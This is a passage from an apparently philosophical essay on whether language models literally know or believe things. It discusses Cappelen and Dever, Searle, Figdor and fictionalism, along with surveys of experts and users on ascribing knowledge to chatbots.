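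### Starting from what models plainly do

Cappelen and Dever think that all this is the wrong way round. We do not use a theory of belief to find out that our neighbours have beliefs, and they see no need for one in the case of ChatGPT. Their argument, as far as it concerns belief, is short:

1. When someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it correctly.
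2. If we can rely on something to give the right answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

They extend it in the same way. Answering a question is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They end with a "full-blown" agent that has beliefs, desires and plans, which they call going the whole hog.

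This is close to the argument that Hofweber and colleagues considered too simple. Cappelen and Dever defend its simplicity by treating the steps as evidence, not as definitions. If we see Jones standing over a corpse holding a knife, we may reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although an innocent person could be in that position. Similarly, correct answers can still be good evidence of knowledge even though a lookup machine could give them without knowing anything. Sceptics would have to identify something that believers have and the lookup machine lacks, and then show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

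Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that the chatbot Claude answers his question when it tells him that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the answer. They object that teachers set tests because correct answers show what students know, and that if Claude does not know the answer, its success looks like a fluke. The first point is fair, but success without knowledge need not be a fluke. A calculator gives correct answers because people designed it to, and an encyclopedia's entries are correct because people checked them. Adam can similarly explain Claude's success by its training, and he can keep consulting it about geography because it has been right before.

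Their account of how a chatbot forms beliefs has a further difficulty. They suggest, as a rough model, that a chatbot believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that the inclination also gives it evidence, much as our sense that a sentence sounds right gives us evidence about grammar. But people can say what they do not believe, as when they lie or act in a play. If being inclined to say something were enough for belief, a chatbot would believe that the Earth is flat whenever a user asked it to play a flat-earther. The account would need some way to distinguish sincere answers from performances.

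The main reply, however, concerns the first premise. Cappelen and Dever support it by claiming that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a reliability well above 99 per cent, on the grounds that hardly anyone mistakes a person for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinker. On their view, since hundreds of millions of users now find that chatbots understand them, there is a great deal of evidence that chatbots do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) attributes such judgements partly to people's habit of thinking of chatbots as human. If so, the number of users who agree adds little evidence, because they may all be making the same mistake.

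Telling people from refrigerators is also an easy test. Things that talk but have no minds are harder cases, and people have done worse at recognizing them. Block refereed a 1991 contest in Boston in which five of the ten judges classified a version of ELIZA as human. ELIZA was a simple program that picked out key words and answered with stock phrases. Cappelen and Dever reply that such illusions do not survive longer conversations, and that people have by now talked to chatbots at enormous length. But a long conversation exposes a bad imitation much more readily than a good one. Cappelen and Dever also point out that readers of fiction readily ascribe minds to creatures with unfamiliar bodies. In fiction, though, the author has already decided whether the creature has a mind, so the readers' agreement does not show that they can detect one.

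Training on human writing also weakens the evidence of belief we get from talking to a chatbot, because it would make the chatbot sound like a believer whether or not it was one. Similarly, if we learn that Jones is an actor and that the corpse is lying on a film set, he might still be a murderer, but the knife is no longer much evidence of it. Training has much less effect on the evidence from an agent that finds and repairs a fault in an unfamiliar program, because sounding as if it understands the program would not be enough to make the repair work.

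## How to tell a literal "knows" from a figurative one

Two programmers can agree about every step an agent took to fix a bug and still disagree about whether it literally knew where the bug was. One may take "it knew" as a literal description, while the other takes it as a convenient figure of speech. English speakers have several ways of saying that a thing knows something without meaning what they would mean if they said it about a person.

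A driver who says "my car knows the way home" is using a metaphor. "That encyclopedia knows its botany" is probably a compliment to the botanists who wrote it, just as "the White House denied the report" refers to the officials who work there. Linguists call this metonymy. Someone who says that a base model knows a lot about medieval farming may likewise be crediting the model with what historians found out.

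Researchers often use "knows" as shorthand. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept this if the writer makes clear how much the word covers. They cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's suggestion to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains the answer". Trying such a replacement is a good way to test whether a word was shorthand. Mitchell's version loses nothing in a report of quiz scores, but it does not work for "the agent knew the folder was empty, so it didn't search it", where "knew" explains why the agent didn't search.

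Scientists also give "know" technical senses. Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test defines one that can be applied without a theory of belief. Yildirim and Paul, whose proposal Freire and colleagues discuss, credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without human understanding. Other cognitive scientists replied that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Yildirim and Paul had not said that they did, so the disagreement is largely about whether the label is wise. The label may be a poor choice, because such names can mislead the people who use them. Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, used the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for names that make a program sound more capable than it is. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, for example, may come to feel that the program understands.

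A new sense of a word can also become an ordinary one. "Memory" now has a second established sense, so saying that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory is literal and doesn't imply that the laptop remembers events. "Say" has one too, which English speakers use of clocks and road signs. "Know" might acquire one for language models, and then "the model knows" would be literally true even if the model didn't know things in the sense that Bob does. Someone makes the claim that philosophers argue about only if they use "knows" in the same sense for the model as for Bob.

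### Three tests of what a speaker means

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an ascription "ironic" if the speaker does not mean it literally, and "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection. A quick test is to add "but not literally" and see whether the speaker has taken anything back. Someone who says "The encyclopedia knows where Burundi is, but not literally" has taken nothing back, and the same goes for someone who says that a phone knows it is in the car park, but not literally. "Alice knows where Burundi is, but not literally" is baffling. Most people who say that a base model knows the plot of *Hamlet* could comfortably add the words if they meant only that it can continue the play. Users of assistants are likely to disagree about whether they could add them. Someone whose agent has just listed the contents of a folder may well feel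 that saying "it knows the folder is empty, but not literally" would take back something true.

The test can mislead in both directions. "Everybody came to the party, but not literally everybody" sounds fine, although the speaker is exaggerating, not using a metaphor. "The clock says ten past four, but not literally" sounds wrong because "says" has an established sense for clocks, even though clocks don't speak.

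Another test is to give one verb two subjects and see whether it has to change its sense. "The patient and the parking permit both expired on Tuesday" sounds like a pun because "expired" means something different for each subject. "Bob and the encyclopedia both know where Burundi is" sounds slightly odd in the same way. "Bob and the assistant both knew the answer" hardly sounds odd at all. Even Shanahan, who thinks "Wikipedia knew" is a figure of speech, lets Alice say something very like this last sentence.

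But a sentence can pass this test even when a word has two different but closely related senses. "Lunch was delicious but took too long" uses "lunch" for both the food and the occasion without sounding odd. A sentence can also fail the test when both senses are literal, as in "The permit and the patient expired."

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, also argues that people *should* want one verb. He imagines two friends who act, feel and reason alike but whose minds have very different inner workings. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, because of this difference, only "schmelieves" it. Anyone choosing a birthday present would want a third word for what the two have in common, and everybody would soon use it. Schwitzgebel concludes that "believe" already means this, or ought to. The argument is persuasive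 about Jordan, who shares everything that Trina's friends care about. An assistant shares less, and may have no feelings about dungarees at all, so how well the argument applies to it depends on how much people care about what it lacks.

The last test is whether the usual consequences of knowing something hold. Only what is true can be known, so people switch from "knows" to "thinks" when something turns out to be false. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a nurse's robot that rolls straight to the drawer where the pills are. We would naturally say that it knows where they are. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, we would naturally say that it *thinks* they are in the drawer, which explains why it goes there. On finding the drawer empty, a sophisticated robot would ask whether somebody had moved the pills or start a search, rather than return to the patient with nothing.

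| | Does "but not literally" take anything back? | Can one verb cover it and Bob? | Do people switch to "thinks" when it is wrong? | Can it be surprised or corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | No | Only as a joke | Rarely; they prefer "says" | No; it needs a new edition |
| Phone | No | With a slight jolt | Yes | A new signal updates it, but nothing surprises it |
| Base model | Usually not | Speakers differ | Sometimes | A correction only changes the text it continues |
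| Assistant | Speakers differ | Usually | Yes | It can accept corrections; surprise is doubtful |

These are judgements about English, and other speakers may not share all of them. The phone is the most instructive case because the tests give different results for it. "It thinks we're still at the airport" sounds natural, so "knows" can be replaced with "thinks", yet most people would happily add "but not literally". A good metaphor keeps many of a word's usual implications, so the ones it drops are more revealing. A person who thought they were still at the airport would wonder why there were no planes, but the phone won't.

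We can use these tests to work out what claim a speaker is making about an assistant, but we have to examine the assistant to find out whether the claim is true. Villagers who said that a witch had cursed their cattle meant it literally and were wrong. Someone who says as a joke that the crow in the garden knows them may be right, since crows can recognise individual human faces.

### Swimming, flying and thinking

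The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, and nobody learns anything about air or water from that difference in usage. Shevlin largely agrees, but he points out that people have good reasons to ask such questions in ordinary words. Someone who wants to know whether an AI companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report on how it works.

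Shevlin also suggests why some mental words are more like "fly" and others more like "swim". By some estimates, around 4 per cent of people report little or no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Many of them still do well on tasks that most people solve by rotating a picture in their heads. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind, so the word "imagery" is partly about how someone does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He thinks belief is comparatively "shallow", because it depends mostly on patterns of behaviour and much less on the internal workings that produce them. If so, machines could have beliefs in the same ordinary sense that aeroplanes fly. Representationalists would disagree, because they think those internal workings matter to whether something has beliefs.

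### Searle's thirsty lawn

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that people often blur the literal and figurative senses of "knows" when they talk about machines. For example, they say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He took this to be a natural metaphor, because people's tools are extensions of their own purposes, but it doesn't show that the door literally knows anything.

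In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three statements. The first is "I am thirsty", said by someone who has drunk nothing all day. The second is that a lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The third is that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The first literally ascribes a mental state, but the second does not, since the lawn only behaves *as if* it were thirsty. The third is also literal, though the French sentence has its meaning only because of people who speak French. Likewise, an encyclopedia's sentence about Burundi literally means that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but the book itself knows this only in the as-if sense, if at all.

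Searle warned that without the distinction between literal and as-if mental states, everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and cleverly found the easiest way. Interpretationists can dismiss this example as they dismiss the apple that wants to reach the ground, but Searle would say that predictive usefulness is irrelevant, because a lawn isn't thirsty however well as-if thirst predicts its colour.

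That is convincing about lawns because everyone already agrees about them. But we can't use the as-if label to decide whether an assistant literally knows anything, because saying that it behaves "only as if" it knew assumes the answer. To decide the case of machines, Searle relied on a separate argument that no one could literally create a mind just by designing a program, and that a machine would also need causal powers equal to the brain's. Daniel Dennett objected to the distinction itself. If you built a robot to look after your frozen body for centuries, Searle would say that its goals were derived from yours. But natural selection built people, in effect, to look after their genes, so by the same reasoning human goals would be derived too. Searle could reply that genes have no goals to pass on, whereas the robot's builder does.

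### Figdor's literalism

Searle treated familiar human cases as the standard. Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018) challenges this by looking at how scientists write. In serious papers, they state that fruit flies make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. Figdor asks whether these verbs are literal. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about the book, she limits the question to peer-reviewed work and leaves out popular writing such as Richard Dawkins on selfish genes. She argues that the verbs are literal and refer to the same capacities in flies or neurons as in people, a view she calls literalism.

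One of her main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for people choosing between two options. It treats a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until there is enough:

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

*x* is the balance of evidence so far, *v* (the drift) is the average rate at which evidence favours the correct option, and the last term is random noise. The chooser picks the correct option if *x* first reaches the threshold *a*, and the wrong one if it first reaches −*a*. With *a* and *σ* both set to 1, a drift of 1 leads to the correct choice 88 per cent of the time, after 0.76 units of time on average. If the options are harder to tell apart and the drift falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 73 per cent and the average time rises to 0.92.

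In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies trained to choose the stronger of two smells. As the model predicts, the flies did worse when the smells were closer in strength. According to Smortchkova's review of *Pieces of Mind*, which has the same title as the book, Figdor argues that the simplest explanation for the model's success with both species is that its parts stand for the same things in both. "Decide" then refers to one capacity, much as "rotate" refers to one activity in planets and atoms. Figdor compares this to how chemistry gave people better standards for what counts as a particular substance.

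Literalism is a claim about meaning. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that all of these statements about flies and bacteria could be false. She insists only that they can be literally true or false. She also says that literalism is limited to living things for now because of the evidence, and that this limit "may well be temporary" given advances in AI.

She rejects three rival views:

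- **The statements are nonsense.** This is Bennett and Hacker's charge, and Figdor replies that it fails by their own standards and that the neuroscientists who know of it do not accept it.
- **They are metaphors.** Her objection is that to say so takes for granted that the word's meaning excludes flies, which is the point at issue.
- **They use a technical sense.** On this view, which Figdor considers her strongest competition, "decide" refers to mere behaviour when a biologist applies it to a fly, or to some watered-down relative of human deciding. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, asks for a principled reason to draw the line there. A mantis shrimp's eyes are very different from ours, but nobody says that it only sees in a technical sense.

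Schwitzgebel in effect defends the technical view for machines. His profile of a believer includes feelings, which a machine may lack, so he proposes the word "belief*" for the rest of the profile. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, uses the fact where it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing all this unless it receives contrary evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an assistant from early 2025, failed this test on a chemistry question. It answered that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then concluded a few lines later that it was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought the models of the time did much better on Paris.

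He expects people to find the asterisk hard to pronounce and drop it, until the new use no longer seems like an extension but "just the literal meaning". The word's meaning would then have changed without anyone having discovered anything about machines. Anyone who still wanted to know whether machines were conscious would need to ask in other words.

### From fruit flies to language models

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, doubts that a shared equation shows as much as Figdor thinks. Engineers use the mathematics of flowing liquids to predict road traffic because flow and density are related in the same way in both, even though traffic is not a liquid. The drift-diffusion model leaves out nearly everything about how decisions are made, so its success with flies is compatible with large differences between flies and humans. Other models of human decision-making, which describe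 steps such as recalling the options and choosing a strategy, have not worked for flies, and Drayson counts this as evidence against Figdor. She adds that even if flies do decide, the word "decide" need not have changed its meaning, because there may just be more deciders than people thought.

Figdor could reply that recalling options and choosing strategies is just how humans happen to decide. But then she needs a way to tell which parts of deciding are essential and which are specific to humans, and an equation that also fits something mindless will not provide one.

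Extending Figdor's case to belief in language models brings further difficulties. The nearest thing to a shared equation is the standard theory of rational choice, which predicts what someone will do from their degrees of belief and preferences. Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicts many of a model's choices, which is the kind of result she would look for. However, a language model, unlike the flies, is trained on records of human decisions, so a match with human behaviour is weaker evidence about the model than about the flies.

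Usage is also less settled in AI research. Figdor's argument begins with scientists who apparently mean what they write, while many AI researchers say that "knows" is only shorthand, and Freire and colleagues want them to use it more sparingly. Smortchkova raises the deeper worry that "decision" in the drift-diffusion model may already be a specialised term when psychologists apply it to people. If so, applying it to flies extends that technical sense, not the everyday one. The same could be true of a "degree of belief" that researchers infer from choices. Still, if literalism is right, nobody can dismiss "the model believes it" as a figure of speech merely because "believes" was first applied to people.

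### Make-believe with chatbots

Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, contrasts telling a neighbour that their cat is on the porch with telling a niece, in a game, "Your giraffe is on my spaceship". The remark to the niece is pretence, not a metaphor or a mistake. Fictionalists think that people who treat chatbots as speakers and knowers are playing this kind of game.

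*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) builds on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that guide what people imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger. People can also learn about the real world through pretence. Someone who hears that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but they learn where the town is. Similarly, Mallory thinks, when Siri produces "Ouagadougou", the user imagines that someone has answered a question, and learns the capital of Burkina Faso.

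Mallory's main argument is that the alternative is mass delusion. He retells a story about Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the ELIZA program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but soon after she began typing to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusion. But if she had believed the program was a person, Mallory says, she should have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in the conversation, as one might be in a play, and wanted privacy.

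This is a better reading of the story than Weizenbaum's, but delusion and pretence are not the only options. A user may literally believe that an assistant knows where Burundi is without believing that it is a person, a new form of life, or capable of suffering. This third possibility also weakens more recent evidence from Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, which describes users who are deeply attached to chatbots yet do not hesitate to wipe the chatbots' memories. These users may be pretending, or they may believe that chatbots know things but have no feelings.

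People who are pretending can usually say so when asked, and they usually stop when something serious depends on the answer. So it would count against fictionalism if users stood by "it knows" on reflection, or took real risks because of it. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, sought legal representation for the company's LaMDA model in 2022 and went public with his claim that it was conscious, which is hard to describe as pretence. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded but says this is not the norm. He also denies that someone arguing with a bot on Twitter is playing make-believe. A fictionalist could say that users pretend without realising it, as Mallory thinks people do with pocket calculators. But if nothing users said or risked could show that they weren't pretending, the theory would no longer predict anything about them.

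Shevlin also objects that companies design companion chatbots to make users forget the pretence, so even people who start out playing may find it hard to keep treating it as a game. His other objection is about why the pretence works so well. We can predict what a character in a play will do because a playwright and an actor, who do have minds, worked it out. If nobody with a mind is behind the chatbot's part, something else must explain why treating it as a knower predicts what it will do. Shevlin considers a parlour game in which each player adds to a picture while seeing only a fragment of what came before, and the result can be striking although no one planned it. He thinks this comparison suits base models, whose voice and personality shift, but not assistants that keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

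Mallory would answer that the language model is the prop, and that its workings and training data give the fictional character its apparent competence, just as Conan Doyle's knowledge gave Sherlock Holmes his. This is reasonable, but we still need to know what those workings are. If they include states that represent facts and guide what the system does, then on some accounts of belief, what users pretend is also true, as it would be if an actor playing a doctor happened to be one.

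## What speakers and experts say when asked

Philosophers' judgements about which uses of "knows" sound literal cover only a small sample of English, so researchers have put such questions to larger groups. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know anything. They recruited 105 unpaid volunteers, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, through mailing lists and contacts at other universities.

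When asked whether models have knowledge now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. Most of the remaining third or so of each group had no opinion, found the question too unclear, or thought it had no factual answer. More people in both groups, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists, accepted that models could have knowledge in theory.

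Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Some of the others may have been thinking of animals, such as dogs, rather than machines.

These percentages are rough. Eleven per cent of the philosophers is only six people, and volunteers may differ from the rest of their profession. The question also didn't define "large language models", so one respondent may have been judging a file of parameters and another ChatGPT. The answers date from 2024, when far fewer people had worked with agents that look things up and test their own conclusions.

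### Five accounts of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues suspected that the two professions disagreed about models partly because they had different ideas of knowledge. They asked respondents to imagine that a scientist had used forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Respondents rated five accounts of what it would take to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreeing and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

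| To know something is to have… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| a true belief (Crispin Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| a true belief with a justification (the traditional analysis) | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that we cannot analyse into belief and other conditions (Timothy Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth (Linda Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
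| a belief that helps one make correct and relevant predictions (J. L. Austin) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Fierro and colleagues illustrate this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers included the claims that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs.

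For the true-belief account, Fierro and colleagues use their strict definition of belief, which rules out contradictions. Llama's answers cannot all be true, so on this account it does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the prediction account, only relevant consequences count and some errors are allowed. Llama does know it on this account, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

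To test for justification, they asked the model to explain its answer step by step. It defined mammals, said that platypuses have fur and produce milk, and acknowledged that, unlike most mammals, they lay eggs. Since these steps were correct, the model passed. A tester could also try to trace the answer to a training text that states the fact.

The virtue account is much harder to apply, because a tester has to show that the model gave its answer out of a concern for truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal states distinguish reliable training texts from unreliable ones, but they regard the problem as open. For Williamson's account, they ask whether the fact is in the model's "knowledge bank". If the bank includes whatever the model says, the model would count as knowing its own mistakes, so they advise against using this test. Williamson would not accept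 it either, since he holds that knowing something entails believing it.

The strict test seems too harsh on Llama. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation like "birds fly", and a zoologist who knows about platypuses might still say it to a class of children. A model that says it, but makes an exception for platypuses when asked about them, has not clearly contradicted itself.

The results partly support the suspicion about definitions. The computer scientists were more willing to count any true belief as knowledge, a fairly easy standard for a model to meet, and more willing to say that models know things. But the explanation is incomplete, because most of them also accepted the virtue account, the hardest for a model to satisfy. We also can't tell from each profession's percentages whether the people who chose an easy definition were the same people who credited models with knowledge.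 The wording may have affected the results too. The version of the true-belief account that respondents saw didn't mention contradictions, and the word "useful" in the prediction account may have put some of them off.

### What users ascribe to chatbots

In July and August 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups, which the researchers called intelligence and experience. Intelligence included knowing, memory, reasoning, planning and deciding, and had an average rating of 59. Experience included happiness, fear, guilt and hope, and had an average rating of 12.

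When people say that ChatGPT knows something, they usually don't seem to mean that it has feelings. This fits the suggestion that users may take "it knows" literally without thinking that they are talking to a person. It also suggests that ordinary speakers don't think knowing requires feeling.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience. Although 57 per cent allowed at least some possibility of it, half of all participants rated it 6 or less out of 100. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes an earlier American survey in which people who were more familiar with AI ascribed more consciousness to language models. In the 2024 study, however, ratings rose with use of companion apps such as Replika but not with use of ordinary chatbots. Companion apps may lead people to see chatbots as conscious, or people who already see them that way may be more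 drawn to the apps.

To study trust, Colombatto and colleagues had the same participants answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice that was presented as ChatGPT's but came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. They could then change their answer, and did so 58 per cent of the time when the advice conflicted with it. Their scores stayed at about 63 per cent because the advice was no more accurate than their own answers.

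Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience followed it slightly less often. Those who rated it as more conscious said they trusted it more, but they did not take more of its advice. The study does not establish that the ratings caused the behaviour, but it suggests that calling a chatbot knowledgeable is more than politeness, because people who think of it that way are more likely to act on what it says. People also act on the output of a pocket calculator, so this does not show that they mean "knows" literally.

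The rating scale leaves the same doubt, since someone who gives ChatGPT 60 for knowing may think that it literally knows a fair amount, or may mean only that it gives correct answers. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems don't have them. Those users were presumably speaking figuratively. Others seem to mean it literally, and Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points to cases of people taking extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a chatbot. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking participants whether they would add "but not literally".

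### How writers use mental verbs

Counting verbs in published writing avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined 601 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology and 49 news articles from 2023. Student annotators sorted the claims into three classes, and a senior academic reviewed their decisions. "We trained the model" counted as non-anthropomorphic. "The model learnt" was ambiguous, because experts take "learnt" as a technical term but other readers may not. "The model knows" counted as explicitly anthropomorphic, as did "understands" and "says".

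Explicit cases made up only 2.9 per cent of the claims in the abstracts and 7.3 per cent of those in the news. But because each news article contains many claims, nearly half of the articles included at least one explicit case, compared with about an eighth of the abstracts. Shardlow and colleagues also trained a program to score older abstracts, and found that anthropomorphic language had increased over time at every venue they examined.

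We cannot infer from these figures how common "knows" is, because they cover a whole class of verbs. We also cannot infer what the writers meant, because the annotators classed "the model knows" as anthropomorphic from the outset. One writer may have meant that the model knows things much as a person does, and another that it scored well on a quiz.

According to News From The States, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied news writing and were surprised to find that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms, and that even "learns" did not always imply that it was like a person. Simply counting such words can mislead because their meaning depends on context. "AI needs a lot of data" no more ascribes a desire than "the soup needs salt" does. "Knows" is harder to explain away like this because it has no equally common use for things without minds. But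 "what ChatGPT knows about you" may refer to stored records, and a reader has to look at the rest of the article to find out.

### Do people mean it about companies?

Newspapers also report that companies want, fear and know things. Experimental philosophers have investigated whether people take such statements literally, and their methods would be useful for studying chatbots too. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it fairly natural to say that the corporation believed or knew something about its business, but odd to say that it was experiencing joy. Colombatto and colleagues later found a similar division in ratings of ChatGPT.

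However, a sentence can sound natural without being literal. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argued in 2013 that people tend to understand such sentences as about the company's members. If "Acme knows that it cannot compete" means that Acme's managers know this, people can accept the sentence without thinking that the company itself has a mind.

In 2014, Anna Jenkins and colleagues found that people were sometimes willing to ascribe a mental state to a group but not to any of its members. This is hard to explain if talk about groups is always shorthand for talk about individuals. In ordinary life, too, a committee may settle on a compromise that none of its members wanted, and we would still say that the committee wants it.

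A similar experiment on chatbots could describe a model that works out an answer none of its developers knew and that appears nowhere in its training text. If people still said the model knew the answer, they could not simply be crediting the humans behind it, as someone does when saying that an encyclopedia "knows its botany". They might still be speaking metaphorically, so the experimenter would have to ask about that too.

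### Knowing without believing

Some people may say that a chatbot knows things but does not believe them. This contradicts the standard view that knowledge requires belief, but ordinary speakers may not share that view. In Radford's original version of the exam story, the student concludes from his right answers that he must have known some history after all. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge, and the debate stalled.

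In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin, using five stories they had written, including the one about Kate and her history exam. For each story, 30 people said whether the main character knew the fact in question, and another 30 said whether the character believed it.

| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
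|---|---|---|
| Kate writes the date she has memorised but thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as able as others, but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens hatching in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
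| Tim has plenty of evidence that his wife is having an affair, but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77 per cent said the character knew and 41 per cent said the character believed. The differences for Ben and Tim were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

Different people answered the two questions, so the percentages do not show that anyone would grant knowledge and deny belief in the same case. Rose and Schaffer checked this by asking the same people both questions about Kate, and just over half said that she knew but did not believe. To test whether respondents were only describing how things seemed to Kate, Rose and Schaffer also asked whether she "actually" knew and "actually" believed. Half still granted knowledge and denied belief.

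Rose and Schaffer confirmed the result but disputed what it meant. They think that many respondents took "believe" to mean conscious endorsement. They also object to Juliet's story, because disapproval of her prejudice may change how people judge her. One of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's own results partly supports the critics. In it, 77 per cent of respondents said that Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, about twice as many as said that she believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that respondents took "thought" to mean something like "guessed". But respondents may also have been reluctant to use the word "believe" even if they took Kate to have an opinion.

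Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, explain the results by distinguishing thin from thick belief. Roughly, someone with a thin belief represents something as true, while a thick belief also involves something like endorsement or emotional commitment. Juliet could then have a thin belief that athletes are equally able without a thick one. By contrast, *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) presents four further studies and argues that philosophers should stop assuming by default that knowledge requires belief. Schwitzgebel (2013) thought that even the critical studies had made the belief condition look less straightforward, though he did not expect this agreement to last.

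Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also offer a theory of how someone could know something without believing it, drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this theory, knowing something means having the capacity to get it right, while believing it means having a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler who can keep six balls in the air but usually drops one has the capacity without the tendency. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, but he is not inclined to this morning.

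This theory would give "it knows but does not believe" a clear, literal meaning. Suppose an assistant says that Gitega is Burundi's political capital, uses this fact correctly to plan a trip, and then abandons it as soon as the user objects. The assistant has some capacity to get the capital right, which an encyclopedia would lack, but no steady tendency to stick to that answer.

If Buckwalter and colleagues are right, the same sentence might mean only that the assistant lacks conviction. The assistant could still have a thin belief about Gitega, which would be consistent with the standard view that knowledge requires belief. So anyone who says that a chatbot knows something without believing it should explain which kind of belief they think it lacks.

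The vignettes offer less support for saying that a machine knows something without believing it than for saying the same of Kate. All five characters are people with many ordinary beliefs, and each is distracted, frightened or divided about one fact. The respondents' answers therefore do not show whether something with no beliefs at all could know facts. A better test would be to describe a student and a chatbot that give the same answers and make the same mistakes, and ask the same people what each knows and believes.

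### Meaning and truth

*AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people think it is. It cites a survey in which displays of emotion and self-reflection did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. Such displays may be poor evidence of consciousness in a system trained on human writing, and a confident tone may be equally poor evidence of knowledge.

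In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, which by law had to be inspected. The jury decided that it was. The jurors were right if "fish" at the time meant any creature that swims in the sea and has fins, but wrong if it meant only cold-blooded animals with gills. Someone could have found out which they meant by asking whether they would change their minds on learning that whales breathe air, but it would have taken a naturalist to tell them whether whales do.

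Researchers could ask users whether they would still say a chatbot knows a fact after learning that it gives a different answer when the question is reworded, or that it never uses the fact in its reasoning. The replies would show what people require for knowledge, but not whether a particular model meets those requirements.

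## Experiments on facts stored inside models

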